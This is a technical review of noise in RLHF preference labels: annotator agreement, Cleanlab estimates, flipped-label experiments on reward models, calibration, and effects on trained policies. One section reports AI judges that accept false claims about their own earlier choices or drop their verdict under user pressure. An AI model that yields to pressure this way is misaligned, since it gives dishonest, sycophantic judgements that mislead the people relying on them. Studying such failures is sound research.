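Wu takes the 63% for HH-RLHF to imply 10–15% noise, which is well below this range. The range could be too low, because it is based on the assumption that annotators' mistakes are independent. If annotators all favor long answers, they agree more often and are wrong more often.

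The summarization study offers a rough test of which extreme is closer to the truth. Its annotators agreed with one another, and with the researchers, about 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three annotators' labels raised agreement with the researchers to 77%, close to the roughly 78% expected if mistakes were equally likely on every pair. If annotators had been guessing on hard pairs, voting would not have helped, because the majority of three random guesses is still random. So most of the disagreement probably came from mistakes that more votes can correct. The team still collected only one label for most pairs so that it could label more pairs.

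### Noise rates against a reference

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from papers published in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy.

| Source of the labels | Task | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench (multi-turn test questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena (users compare two chatbots) | 22–36% |
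| AI judges | HH-RLHF | 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions, with web search) | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

On MT-Bench, the only task with figures for both, AI judges were no noisier than crowd workers. The other rows are harder to interpret because, for most of these datasets, the only available reference is another set of human labels. A reward model's noise rate is then how often it disagrees with those labels, so every human mistake it avoids counts against it. If 16% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect reward model has a noise rate of 16%. The range of 20–40% therefore measures how often two imperfect sources disagree, and the share of wrong labels in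 either one is probably lower.

### Labels that Cleanlab flags

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, to estimate noise in five public datasets without a second set of labels. They used the estimates to motivate SelectiveRM, a noise-tolerant training method.

| Dataset | Labeled by | Share flagged |
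|---|---|---|
| SHP (replies on Reddit) | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback (answers from many models) | GPT-4 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer (answers rated for helpfulness) | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (answers to risky requests) | People and AI | 1.4% |

Cleanlab is based on confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. The user splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part from the content, using a classifier trained on the other parts, so that no classifier predicts labels it was trained on. Cleanlab then sets the threshold for each label to the average probability that the classifier gives that label on the examples that carry it. If the threshold for "bad" is 0.6, a response labeled "good" becomes a suspect when the classifier gives "bad" a probability of 0.65. Cleanlab estimates the noise rate from the number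 of suspects and flags the strongest ones.

A flag therefore means that a classifier gave the label a relatively low probability, which a weak classifier often does. If a classifier has learned nothing, its probabilities have no relation to the labels. About half of the responses labeled "good" will then have an above-average probability of being "bad", and about half of those labeled "bad" will have an above-average probability of being "good". Cleanlab would flag roughly half the data even if every label were correct. The 47.8% for SHP is close to this rate.

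The SHP estimate also conflicts with the figures that Gao and colleagues collected. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, any model would disagree with at least 48% of the labels, but the reward model in their table disagrees with only 26%.

The format of the data probably explains much of the discrepancy. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs, so they most likely labeled each chosen response "good" and each rejected one "bad" and classified them separately. A chosen response can be a poor answer that beat a worse one, and a classifier given only that response could reasonably label it bad. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF come with ratings of individual responses, which are much easier to predict from a single response. The gap between 39% and 6% is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's annotators were less careful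 than GPT-4.

Low flag rates can also mislead, because Cleanlab is best at finding isolated mistakes that contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. If GPT-4 consistently overrates long answers, a classifier trained on its ratings will learn to do the same, and Cleanlab will not flag the errors. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three datasets with few flags as reliable ground truth for their experiments.

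### Disagreement that is not error

The agreement and noise rates above count differences of taste as errors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what people disagree about, using the individual annotations behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. MultiPref annotators compared the two responses directly, while HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the ratings as the preference.

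A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them expressed only slight preferences or ties. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who audited only the published labels would have missed many of these cases.

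Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length or detail played a part in 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. In MultiPref, 20% of the diverging pairs involved two refusals, and annotators disagreed over which refusal was better.

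Mistakes in the responses, such as made-up facts, contributed to 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These are the pairs where an annotator most likely missed something. They make up about 5% and 6% of all pairs, far below the 20–40% that Gao and colleagues report. But annotator errors can also fall into the other categories, because someone who skims a long answer and picks the short one looks just like someone who prefers short answers.

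The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement themselves. They built their list of causes from 100 pairs per dataset and tested it on 50 more, where three of them labeled the causes independently and reached a kappa of just under 0.6. They didn't ask annotators for their reasons. They also didn't show anyone the same pair twice, which would help separate stable tastes from passing lapses. The study makes a good case that much disagreement is legitimate, but its claim that most of it comes from taste rather than error is less well supported.

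Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. It gave its favored response an average win probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and about the same on diverging pairs. Training on every individual label lowered the 79% to 67%, but the model still failed to distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones. Reward models that output a distribution of scores were better at identifying diverging pairs, with an AUC 0.16 higher.

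### Swapping people's choices

Wu tested how firmly people hold the preferences they give. The experiment is based on research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you turned down. In the classic 2005 version, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then received the other photograph. In 87% of cases, they explained their "choice" without noticing the switch.

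Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response labeled as their selection and were asked to justify it in writing. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants explicitly objected on 18 of these 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). The interval treats the trials as independent, but each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Thirty-nine participants missed all four swaps.

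The written justifications suggest that fewer people changed their minds than the 91% implies. In 34.5% of the swap trials, the justification described the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 35.5%, it was too vague to match to either response ("Good response. I like it"). In only 21% did the participant praise something specific to the swapped response. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation afterwards despite never objecting during the task, so some people probably noticed and carried on.

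The experiment shows that annotators are a poor safeguard against a pipeline that accidentally swaps labels, because they probably wouldn't object if they saw the swapped record. It also suggests that many of the preferences were weak to begin with. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The experiment doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because each participant had already clicked on the response they preferred, and in ordinary annotation that click is the label. Real annotation platforms also don't swap responses, often keep both on the screen, and usually don't ask for a justification.

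Wu acknowledges most of these differences from real annotation, along with the small sample and the use of language models to code the justifications. Professional annotators with detailed instructions might do better. Wu leaves the repeat test, in which the same person labels a pair twice, for future work.

### The same test on AI judges

AI judges could avoid the problem if they kept track of their choices. Wu gave fifteen language models 200 HH-RLHF pairs each. For each pair, the model chose a response and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked the model for preferring the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

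The models could catch the error by rereading their own explanation, so Wu repeated the test with a first answer that contained only the choice. Acceptance of the false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most notably from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1, while six models still caught nearly every false claim. The paper's abstract describes a surge to over 50% but omits that this was atypical of the models tested.

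Open pressure changed the judges' choices much more often than a false claim did. When the message described the judge's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen judges because a coding error mixed the two manipulations for the other two. Since the message stated the original choice correctly, the judges evidently switched to agree with the user rather than because of confusion about what they had chosen.

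Models also accepted false claims more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu classified a preference as strong if it matched the human label in HH-RLHF and weak if it didn't. This measure is questionable because people often disagree with those labels, so a model could be quite sure of a choice classified as weak.

These failures pose little practical risk to preference datasets, because a developer who uses an AI judge normally asks for one verdict and records it, and nobody argues with the judge afterwards. The results matter more for setups in which judges debate, revise their verdicts, or read comments from the user whose conversation they are grading. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones, so the exact rates have probably changed.

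### A scoring bug in UltraFeedback

Software bugs can corrupt more labels than annotators' mistakes. According to Wu, a bug in UltraFeedback's scores went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until someone inspected examples by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

Wu gives no source for this account and doesn't explain the bug, so the figure may be unreliable. Even if it is right, fewer than half of all possible pairs may have been in the wrong order. UltraFeedback contains several responses to each prompt, and when the top two have similar scores, a small correction can change which one comes first while leaving most of the other comparisons unchanged. If the figure is right, the bug still altered far more labels than the 6% that Cleanlab flagged in UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues don't say whether they used the corrected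 scores. Even if they didn't, a classifier could have missed the bug, because a bug that always treats the same kind of response in the same way creates a pattern that the classifier can learn.

### How similar the two responses are

Shen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair across four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF, and a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons released by LMSYS. They excluded examples longer than 512 tokens, along with the ties in the LMSYS data. HH-RLHF had many more pairs with high similarity than any of the other three. Several other embedding models gave highly correlated results, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of embedding.

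The main reason seems to be how the developers produced the responses. Both responses in an HH-RLHF pair came from models of the same family, which had learned from similar data and tended to answer in similar ways. UltraFeedback pools answers from different models, so one answer in a pair might be a short paragraph and the other a long list.

However, using a wider range of models doesn't guarantee dissimilar pairs. The LMSYS responses came from a more diverse set of models than those in any of the other three datasets, yet similar pairs still outnumbered dissimilar ones. One reason is probably that embeddings mostly capture topic, and two sensible answers to the same question share a topic. The prompts matter too, since a request for a capital city allows less variety than a request for a poem.

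HH-RLHF thus combines unusually similar responses with unusually low agreement, as the Lipschitz argument of Procaccia and colleagues predicts. Comparing datasets gives only weak evidence for that link, because they also differ in their tasks, annotators and instructions. The summarization study allows a better comparison because the same researchers did the same task throughout. They agreed least when both summaries came from the same policy, but the team did not measure how similar the summaries were. Two samples from one policy are probably close in both wording and quality, and it is impossible to tell from the agreement rates alone which kind of similarity made the choice hard.

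## Reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels

Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers measure the effect of label errors by adding some deliberately. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs, train a reward model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. The original labels may already contain errors, so a flip rate of 0% doesn't mean that every label is right.

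### Accuracy with 30% of labels flipped

Shen and colleagues ran this experiment on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and the LMSYS comparisons. They started from four models: OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), Llama 2 7B, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs after training with 30% of the labels flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

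| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

They conclude that flipping labels doesn't affect performance until the flip rate reaches 30–40%, and they call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant". On RewardBench, a public test for reward models with about 3,000 pairs, scores in the chat and safety categories also barely changed until the flip rate reached 40%. In the reasoning and hard chat categories, most of the models did too poorly for a meaningful comparison.

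The percentages in the table make the reward models look better than they are, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's accuracy peaks at 65%, guessing achieves 77% of that peak. The lowest figure in the table, 78.9% for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, would then mean an accuracy of 51%, barely better than guessing. The 65% is illustrative but realistic for HH-RLHF, where a smaller model in a later experiment seems to have reached about 67%. With a peak of 75%, the same figure would mean an accuracy of 59%, and the model would have kept 37% of its advantage over guessing.

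Most of the other entries are moderate losses. For example, 95.4% of a 75% peak accuracy is 71.6%, which keeps 86% of the peak's advantage over 50% chance. That is a respectable result for a dataset with nearly a third of its labels reversed, but "unaffected" is too strong a description.

Llama 2 7B and its chat version differ a lot on HH-RLHF (78.9% against 92.7%). Shen and colleagues mention that the chat model's earlier RLHF training included part of HH-RLHF, so it had probably already learned from many of these pairs with unflipped labels. This can't fully explain the gap, because there is also a smaller one on PKU-SafeRLHF, which came out after the chat model. The table has no error bars, so one bad training run could be responsible for the 78.9%. There is no sign here that bigger models are more robust to flipped labels, since Llama 2 7B kept less of its peak than the two smaller base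 models on every dataset.

A likely reason for the robustness is that these datasets contain more pairs than a reward model needs to reach a decent accuracy. In theory, flipping 30% of the labels leaves at most about a sixth of the information. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the full dataset's accuracy, while at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF was needed. A developer with 160,000 pairs can therefore lose most of the information in them and still get a similar accuracy. These results don't show that the same is true with only 5,000 pairs, and it probably isn't.

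In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on randomly flipped labels. Its best RewardBench score was already declining at 10–20% flips, and at 50% it was no better than chance. They also tested their own reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a score. It did better with 10–20% flips than with none, and at 50% its score dropped and then partly recovered. The recovery can't come from the labels, because at 50% flips they contain no information about which response is better. Jian and colleagues attribute it partly to ranking ability left over from an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

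### Why calibration error falls as noise rises

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Shen and colleagues also found that the probability each reward model gave to the labelled winner on RewardBench moved toward 0.5 as they flipped more labels. This happened with every dataset and model size, but fastest with HH-RLHF and LMSYS. The LMSYS models kept 92–95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, so a reward model can lose most of its confidence and remain nearly as accurate.

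They suggest that HH-RLHF's fast collapse is a sign of noisier labels to begin with. That is plausible, since noisier labels produce smaller margins, which start out closer to 0.5. But pairs that really are close in quality would have the same effect.

The flips also appeared to improve calibration, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. For example, responses that a well-calibrated model gives an 80% chance of winning should win about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping predictions of similar probability, then averaging the gaps between each group's average prediction and actual win rate. For the Llama 2 7B Chat reward model trained on UltraFeedback, ECE on RewardBench fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30% flips.

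If one records only the predicted probability that the labelled winner of each preference pair wins, every prediction above 50% is right by definition, so the win rate in any bin above 50% is always 100%. Shen and colleagues avoid this by listing each pair twice, once in each order, so that exactly half of the entries are wins.

A reward model that can't tell better responses from worse ones can still have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If it gives 50% to every comparison, all its predictions fall in one bin, where the win rate is also 50%. Training with half the labels flipped produces roughly such a model.

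With 30% of labels flipped, the model still predicts preferences better than chance, and its ECE improves for a different reason. The model trained on the original labels was probably overconfident. Suppose it gives the response it favors an average probability of 88% but is right only 70% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. With the flipped labels, the ideal prediction can never exceed 70%, even for a pair with an obvious winner. Average confidence might then fall to 59% and accuracy to 68%, for an ECE of 0.09. The model is now underconfident and slightly less accurate, but its ECE has halved because ECE measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction.

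A developer can improve calibration without flipping any labels by dividing all the margins by a constant chosen on held-out data. The same response in each pair still scores higher. Low calibration error is therefore poor evidence of clean training labels, and should at least appear next to accuracy.

### Margins fall before accuracy does

Wu measured the margins directly on the full HH-RLHF dataset, with 8,552 pairs for testing. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. The two models were DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter network built to read text rather than generate it, and Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google. Wu trained each model for one pass through the data and repeated every run with different random seeds, five for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

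Accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower with 10% of the labels flipped than with none flipped, 2.5 points lower at 20%, 4.5 at 30%, and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. The model trained on the original labels therefore got about 67% of the test pairs right. The mean reward margin declined much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the margins and estimated that they halve at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

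Wu's abstract describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" when the margin halves. That is fair for DeBERTa, but flipping 30% of the labels removes 4.5 of the 17.4 points by which the model's accuracy exceeds guessing, or about a quarter.

At a 10% flip rate, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model picked a different winner than the model trained on the original labels in 11.3% of test pairs. These figures imply that the choice went from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%. Some of this is ordinary variation, since two runs on identical labels would also disagree on some pairs. At a 30% flip rate, the share of changed winners rose to 20.4%.

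When the share of randomly flipped labels rose from zero to 50%, the share of test pairs that the model got right with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero. The share it got wrong with high confidence didn't increase. Random flips therefore make a reward model less confident, as the theory predicts, but don't teach it false preferences.

The effect of smaller score margins depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the responses, so smaller margins do no harm if the order stays the same. In Wu's best-of-N test, however, heavily corrupted models did choose worse responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives the policy's typical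 responses scores that are too close together. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores can improve the true quality of the policy's responses faster.

Flipped labels shrink the gaps between reward scores, and they shrink large gaps most. A developer can partly correct this by multiplying all the scores by a constant or by lowering β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rescaling restores the average gap but still leaves the scores of excellent responses too close to those of good ones.

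### Why the two halving points differ

According to statistical theory, random flips halve the ideal margin at a rate of no more than 25%. DeBERTa's rate of 16.3% is within this limit, but Gemma's 32.6% exceeds it.

The errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu puts at 10–15% of labels, can't explain the excess. If 12% of labels were wrong to begin with, Gemma's halving point corresponds to about 37% wrong labels in total, and DeBERTa's to 24%. But the 25% limit applies only to the added flips, however many of the original labels were already wrong. Existing errors reduce the starting margin, which moves the halving point closer to 25% but never past it.

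Errors in the test labels can't explain it either. If they are random, they reduce the measured margin by the same factor at every flip rate, so the margin still halves at the same flip rate.

The estimate is fairly uncertain. Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%, where Gemma's halving point lies, so its exact position depends on the shape of the fitted curve. That curve is S-shaped and the theoretical one isn't, but this difference probably doesn't account for the whole excess over 25%, because fitting the same curve to margins that decline in a straight line to zero at 50% gives a halving point close to 25%. The halving point also varied across the three Gemma seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. A true value of 25% would be more than two standard deviations from the estimate, which is unlikely but hard to rule out with three runs.

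Another possibility is that Gemma's training was incomplete. The theory applies to a model that has fully fitted its labels, and one pass through the data may not be enough for that. Suppose a fully trained model would reach a margin of 2 with no flips and 0.63 with 30% flips, but a model can only reach about 1 in one pass. The model trained on the original labels stops at 1, while the one trained on flipped labels gets close to 0.63. The measured margin then falls by around 40%, whereas it would fall by 69% after full training.

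Plain gradient descent wouldn't produce this result, because flipped labels partly cancel one another and so also slow training. But the usual optimizers for language models rescale the gradient, so a weaker gradient doesn't necessarily mean smaller steps. This explanation seems the most plausible of those considered here, and training Gemma for longer would test it.

DeBERTa's margin, by contrast, shrinks faster than expected. It halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped, which theory predicts for pairs with a reward gap of about 2.7, where the better response wins 94% of the time. Most HH-RLHF pairs can't be that clear, given that researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of them. For a gap of 1, the margin should halve at 23.5%. Perhaps DeBERTa was overconfident when trained on the original labels, as calibration results suggest Shen and colleagues' model was, and the flips removed that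 overconfidence first.

Wu interprets the difference between the two models as a sign that larger models tolerate more corruption. But two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and DeBERTa and Gemma also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate. If anything, the accuracy figures from Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate less corruption.

### Length as a fallback

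As the useful signal weakens, other influences on the reward become easier to see. Wu computed correlations between the reward and 13 surface features of the response, such as the number of sentences, list items and question marks. The correlation with length in characters rose from 0.16 with no flipped labels to 0.22 with 10% or 20% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped.

With 50% of labels flipped, Wu reports a correlation of 0.39 between score and response length, and concludes that a model trained on pure noise orders responses by length. This figure isn't comparable with the others because it is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the scores, while the others are Pearson correlations, which use their actual values. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15, slightly lower than with no flips. Even a Spearman correlation of 0.39 means that length accounts for only about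 15% of the variation in rank, so Wu's conclusion is exaggerated.

The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 is a valid comparison and a real concern. Random flips shouldn't create a preference for long answers, because they are equally likely to reverse a label whether the longer or the shorter answer was preferred. The preference must come from the original labels, the pretrained network or the training process. One explanation is that a model can learn to use length from a few examples but needs many to learn accuracy or tact, so it relies more on length when it has less usable information. A policy trained against such a reward model would be rewarded more for padding its answers.

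### Flipping only the easy or the hard pairs

Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the highest margins (the "easy" pairs) in one condition and the 30% with the lowest margins (the "hard" pairs) in another. Flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the easy pairs left most of it intact. In DeBERTa, the hard flips changed the predicted winner in 40% of test pairs and the easy flips in 23%, close to the 20.4% for random flips at the same rate.

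Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging than errors on clear ones. If so, this would be bad news, because annotators make most of their mistakes on ambiguous pairs.

The theory predicts the opposite, that reversing easy pairs (those with large reward gaps) does more harm than reversing hard ones (those with small gaps). Suppose a reward model has a single feature, and 30% of pairs have a reward gap of 0.5, 40% have a gap of 1, and 30% have a gap of 3. At the start of training, each pair pulls the model in the right direction with a strength proportional to its gap times the amount by which the better response's chance of being preferred exceeds 50%. The pairs with a gap of 3 supply 79% of the total pull, and those with a gap of 0.5 supply less than 4%. Reversing all the hard pairs therefore leaves 93% of the original pull, while reversing all the easy ones makes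 the model learn the wrong order.

A deep network could do things this toy model can't, such as identify the easy pairs by their content and learn a reversed rule for them alone. If that had happened, the mean margin should have collapsed, because those pairs contribute the most to it, but it didn't.

How the pairs were chosen doesn't resolve the puzzle either. If the margins came from a trained reward model and Wu ranked the pairs from most negative margin to most positive, the lowest 30% would mostly be pairs where that model scored the rejected response higher. Reversing those labels would make the data more consistent with that model's scores.

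The reported pattern would fit the calculation quite well if the two conditions were swapped. It may instead reflect something about deep reward models that the theory leaves out. Either way, the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to decide how to spend an annotation budget.

The hard condition is also more severe than any labeling errors annotators are likely to make. Wu reversed every label on the hardest 30% of pairs, while annotators who can't tell the responses apart would get about half of those labels wrong, or about 15% of the dataset. Errors from guessing would also partly cancel out, whereas reversing every label in the group teaches the model a consistent but false rule.

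### Random labels are not flipped labels

Some experiments replace labels with random ones instead of reversing them. If a label can only be "A is better" or "B is better", a random replacement matches the original half the time, so randomizing 50% of the labels reverses about 25% of all labels.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, added noise to HelpSteer2, a preference dataset whose annotations also indicate how much better one response is. Each label is one of seven levels, from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. In a chosen share of the training pairs, they replaced the label with a random draw from the seven levels. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B with a loss that uses these levels, so it is not a plain Bradley-Terry model.

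When one response in a pair is really better, three of the seven levels are wrong about which it is, three are right, and one is a tie. For each share of random labels, the table gives the share of reversed winners and the flip rate that would weaken the average preference by the same amount, counting a tie as half a reversal. RM-Bench is a harder benchmark that tests whether reward models score responses correctly despite differences in style.

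| Random labels | Reversed winners | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The last row, not the 50% row, corresponds to a 50% flip rate. Performance there is close to chance, because a model can learn nothing from labels when half of them are flipped. Mistaking the 50% row for a 50% flip rate would make the method seem extraordinarily robust.

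Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a milder error, in which the label moves one level up or down. RewardBench scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they shifted every label. They interpret this as strong robustness to annotators who misjudge the strength of a preference. The result is less surprising given that a one-level shift can never reverse which response is preferred. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

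Small differences between these scores probably mean little. In RewardBench's reasoning category, the model scored 0.804 with no noise, 0.619 with 50% random labels, and 0.724 with 75%. It scored 0.881 with every label shifted by one level, well above the noise-free result. More noise shouldn't help, so the category scores evidently vary by several points for other reasons. Reasoning also accounts for about half of the overall score's drop from 0.843 to 0.804. Scores clearly tend to decline as more labels are randomized, but the exact effect of the first 25% is uncertain.

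The experiment offers some evidence that reward models don't just memorize wrong labels. The model made five passes through fewer than 9,000 examples, and its fit to the training labels got worse as the labels became more random. When all the labels were random, the fit barely improved during training. Longer training or a higher learning rate could lead to more memorization.

### Noisy test sets hide the damage

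All these experiments test the reward model on labels that may be wrong. Suppose a model picks the truly better response 90% of the time, and a random quarter of the test labels are wrong. The model matches the label when both are right (67.5% of pairs) or both are wrong (2.5%), so its measured accuracy is 70%. A perfect model would score 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 65%, so the real ten-point difference between it and the first model would look like five points.

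The accuracy losses that Wu reports are probably too small, because the test labels in HH-RLHF come from the same process as the training labels, so they are likely noisy too. If a quarter of the test labels are randomly wrong, the true loss is 9 points rather than 4.5 at a 30% flip rate, and 1.8 points rather than 0.9 at 10%. The true accuracy of the model trained on the original labels would be about 85% rather than the measured 67%. The test set can't have more than 33% random errors, because even a perfect model would then score below 67%.

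Such small losses are hard to detect. With 8,552 test pairs, a measured accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a developer who sees only a drop of 0.9 points would reasonably ignore it. Comparing two models on each test pair is more sensitive because it leaves out the pairs on which they agree. In Wu's results, this kind of test detected the 10% flip rate in 64% of comparisons between single models, and the 20% rate every time. But the test requires a reference model trained on labels without the added flips, which a developer with a bug in the pipeline usually doesn't have.

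One way to compare experiments with different test sets is to measure the fraction of a reward model's above-chance accuracy that remains when some training labels are flipped. Random errors in the test labels shrink above-chance accuracy by the same factor with and without the flips, so they don't change this fraction.

| Model and test set | Flip rate or equivalent | Share of edge kept |
|---|---|---|
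| DeBERTa, HH-RLHF | 10% | 95% |
| DeBERTa, HH-RLHF | 20% | 86% |
| DeBERTa, HH-RLHF | 30% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 12.5% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 25% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 37.5% | 65% |

The two sets of results are close, despite differences in model size, training data and loss function. Flipping a quarter of the labels reduces a reward model's ability to pick the preferred response by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

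The cancellation works only if the errors in the test set are random. Pan and colleagues flip only the training labels, which keeps the artificial noise out of the evaluation but leaves any bias from the original annotators in the test sets. If annotators choose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one in 20% of pairs, in both the training and the test set, a reward model that learns this bias gets full credit on those pairs, and a model that prefers the correct answers loses 20 percentage points. Measured accuracy is then higher for the biased model, and only a test set labelled by someone without the same bias can reveal the problem.

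## Policies trained or selected with noisy preferences

Developers train reward models to improve a policy's responses, so the effect of label noise on those responses matters most. Researchers measure this effect by training a policy on noisy preferences, or by using a reward model trained on them to select among a policy's responses, and then scoring the results with a gold reward model.

### How win rates fall as noise rises

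Gao and colleagues measured how noise rates up to 50% affect a 770-million-parameter version of Google's older T5 model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in HH-RLHF dialogues. The starting policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. The 11-billion-parameter gold model picked the better response in each pair. They then corrupted these labels with random flips, the temperature scheme or the simulated AI judge, and trained the policy on the corrupted labels with DPO. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's response above the starting policy's.

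Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. A policy trained with 45% noise still won more than half of its comparisons. With 50% noise it won fewer than half, so training on pure noise made the policy worse than no training.

Gao and colleagues state in their abstract that a 10-point increase in the noise rate can lower the win rate by 30 points, but this holds only when the noise rate is above 40%. They put the noise rate in real datasets at 20–40%, and over most of that range the losses in their experiments were much smaller.

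The collapse probably came late partly because they had plenty of data. If they used all 93,000 training examples for the summarization task, at four pairs each, they had about 370,000 pairs. By the (1 − 2ε)² formula, random flips reduce this to the equivalent of at most 134,000 clean pairs at 20% noise, 15,000 at 40%, and 3,700 at 45%. A small policy may learn nearly as much from 134,000 pairs as from 370,000, but probably not from 3,700. If so, a developer with 5,000 pairs would see serious losses at much lower noise rates.

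The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same rate, which is a little surprising. Gao and colleagues' settings for the simulated judge imply that the gap in gold reward between two summaries of the same post was roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3. With gaps of that size, a judge that gets 20% of pairs wrong makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. If each pair is weighted by its gap, the judge's correct labels outweigh its wrong ones by 81% of the total weight, compared with 60% when 20% of labels are flipped at random. The judge's 20% error rate should therefore do about as much damage as 10% random flips. At low noise rates, that difference would change the win rate by only a few points and could easily go unnoticed. It should be easier to see at around 40% noise, where the win-rate curves are steep, but Gao and colleagues report no significant difference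 there either.

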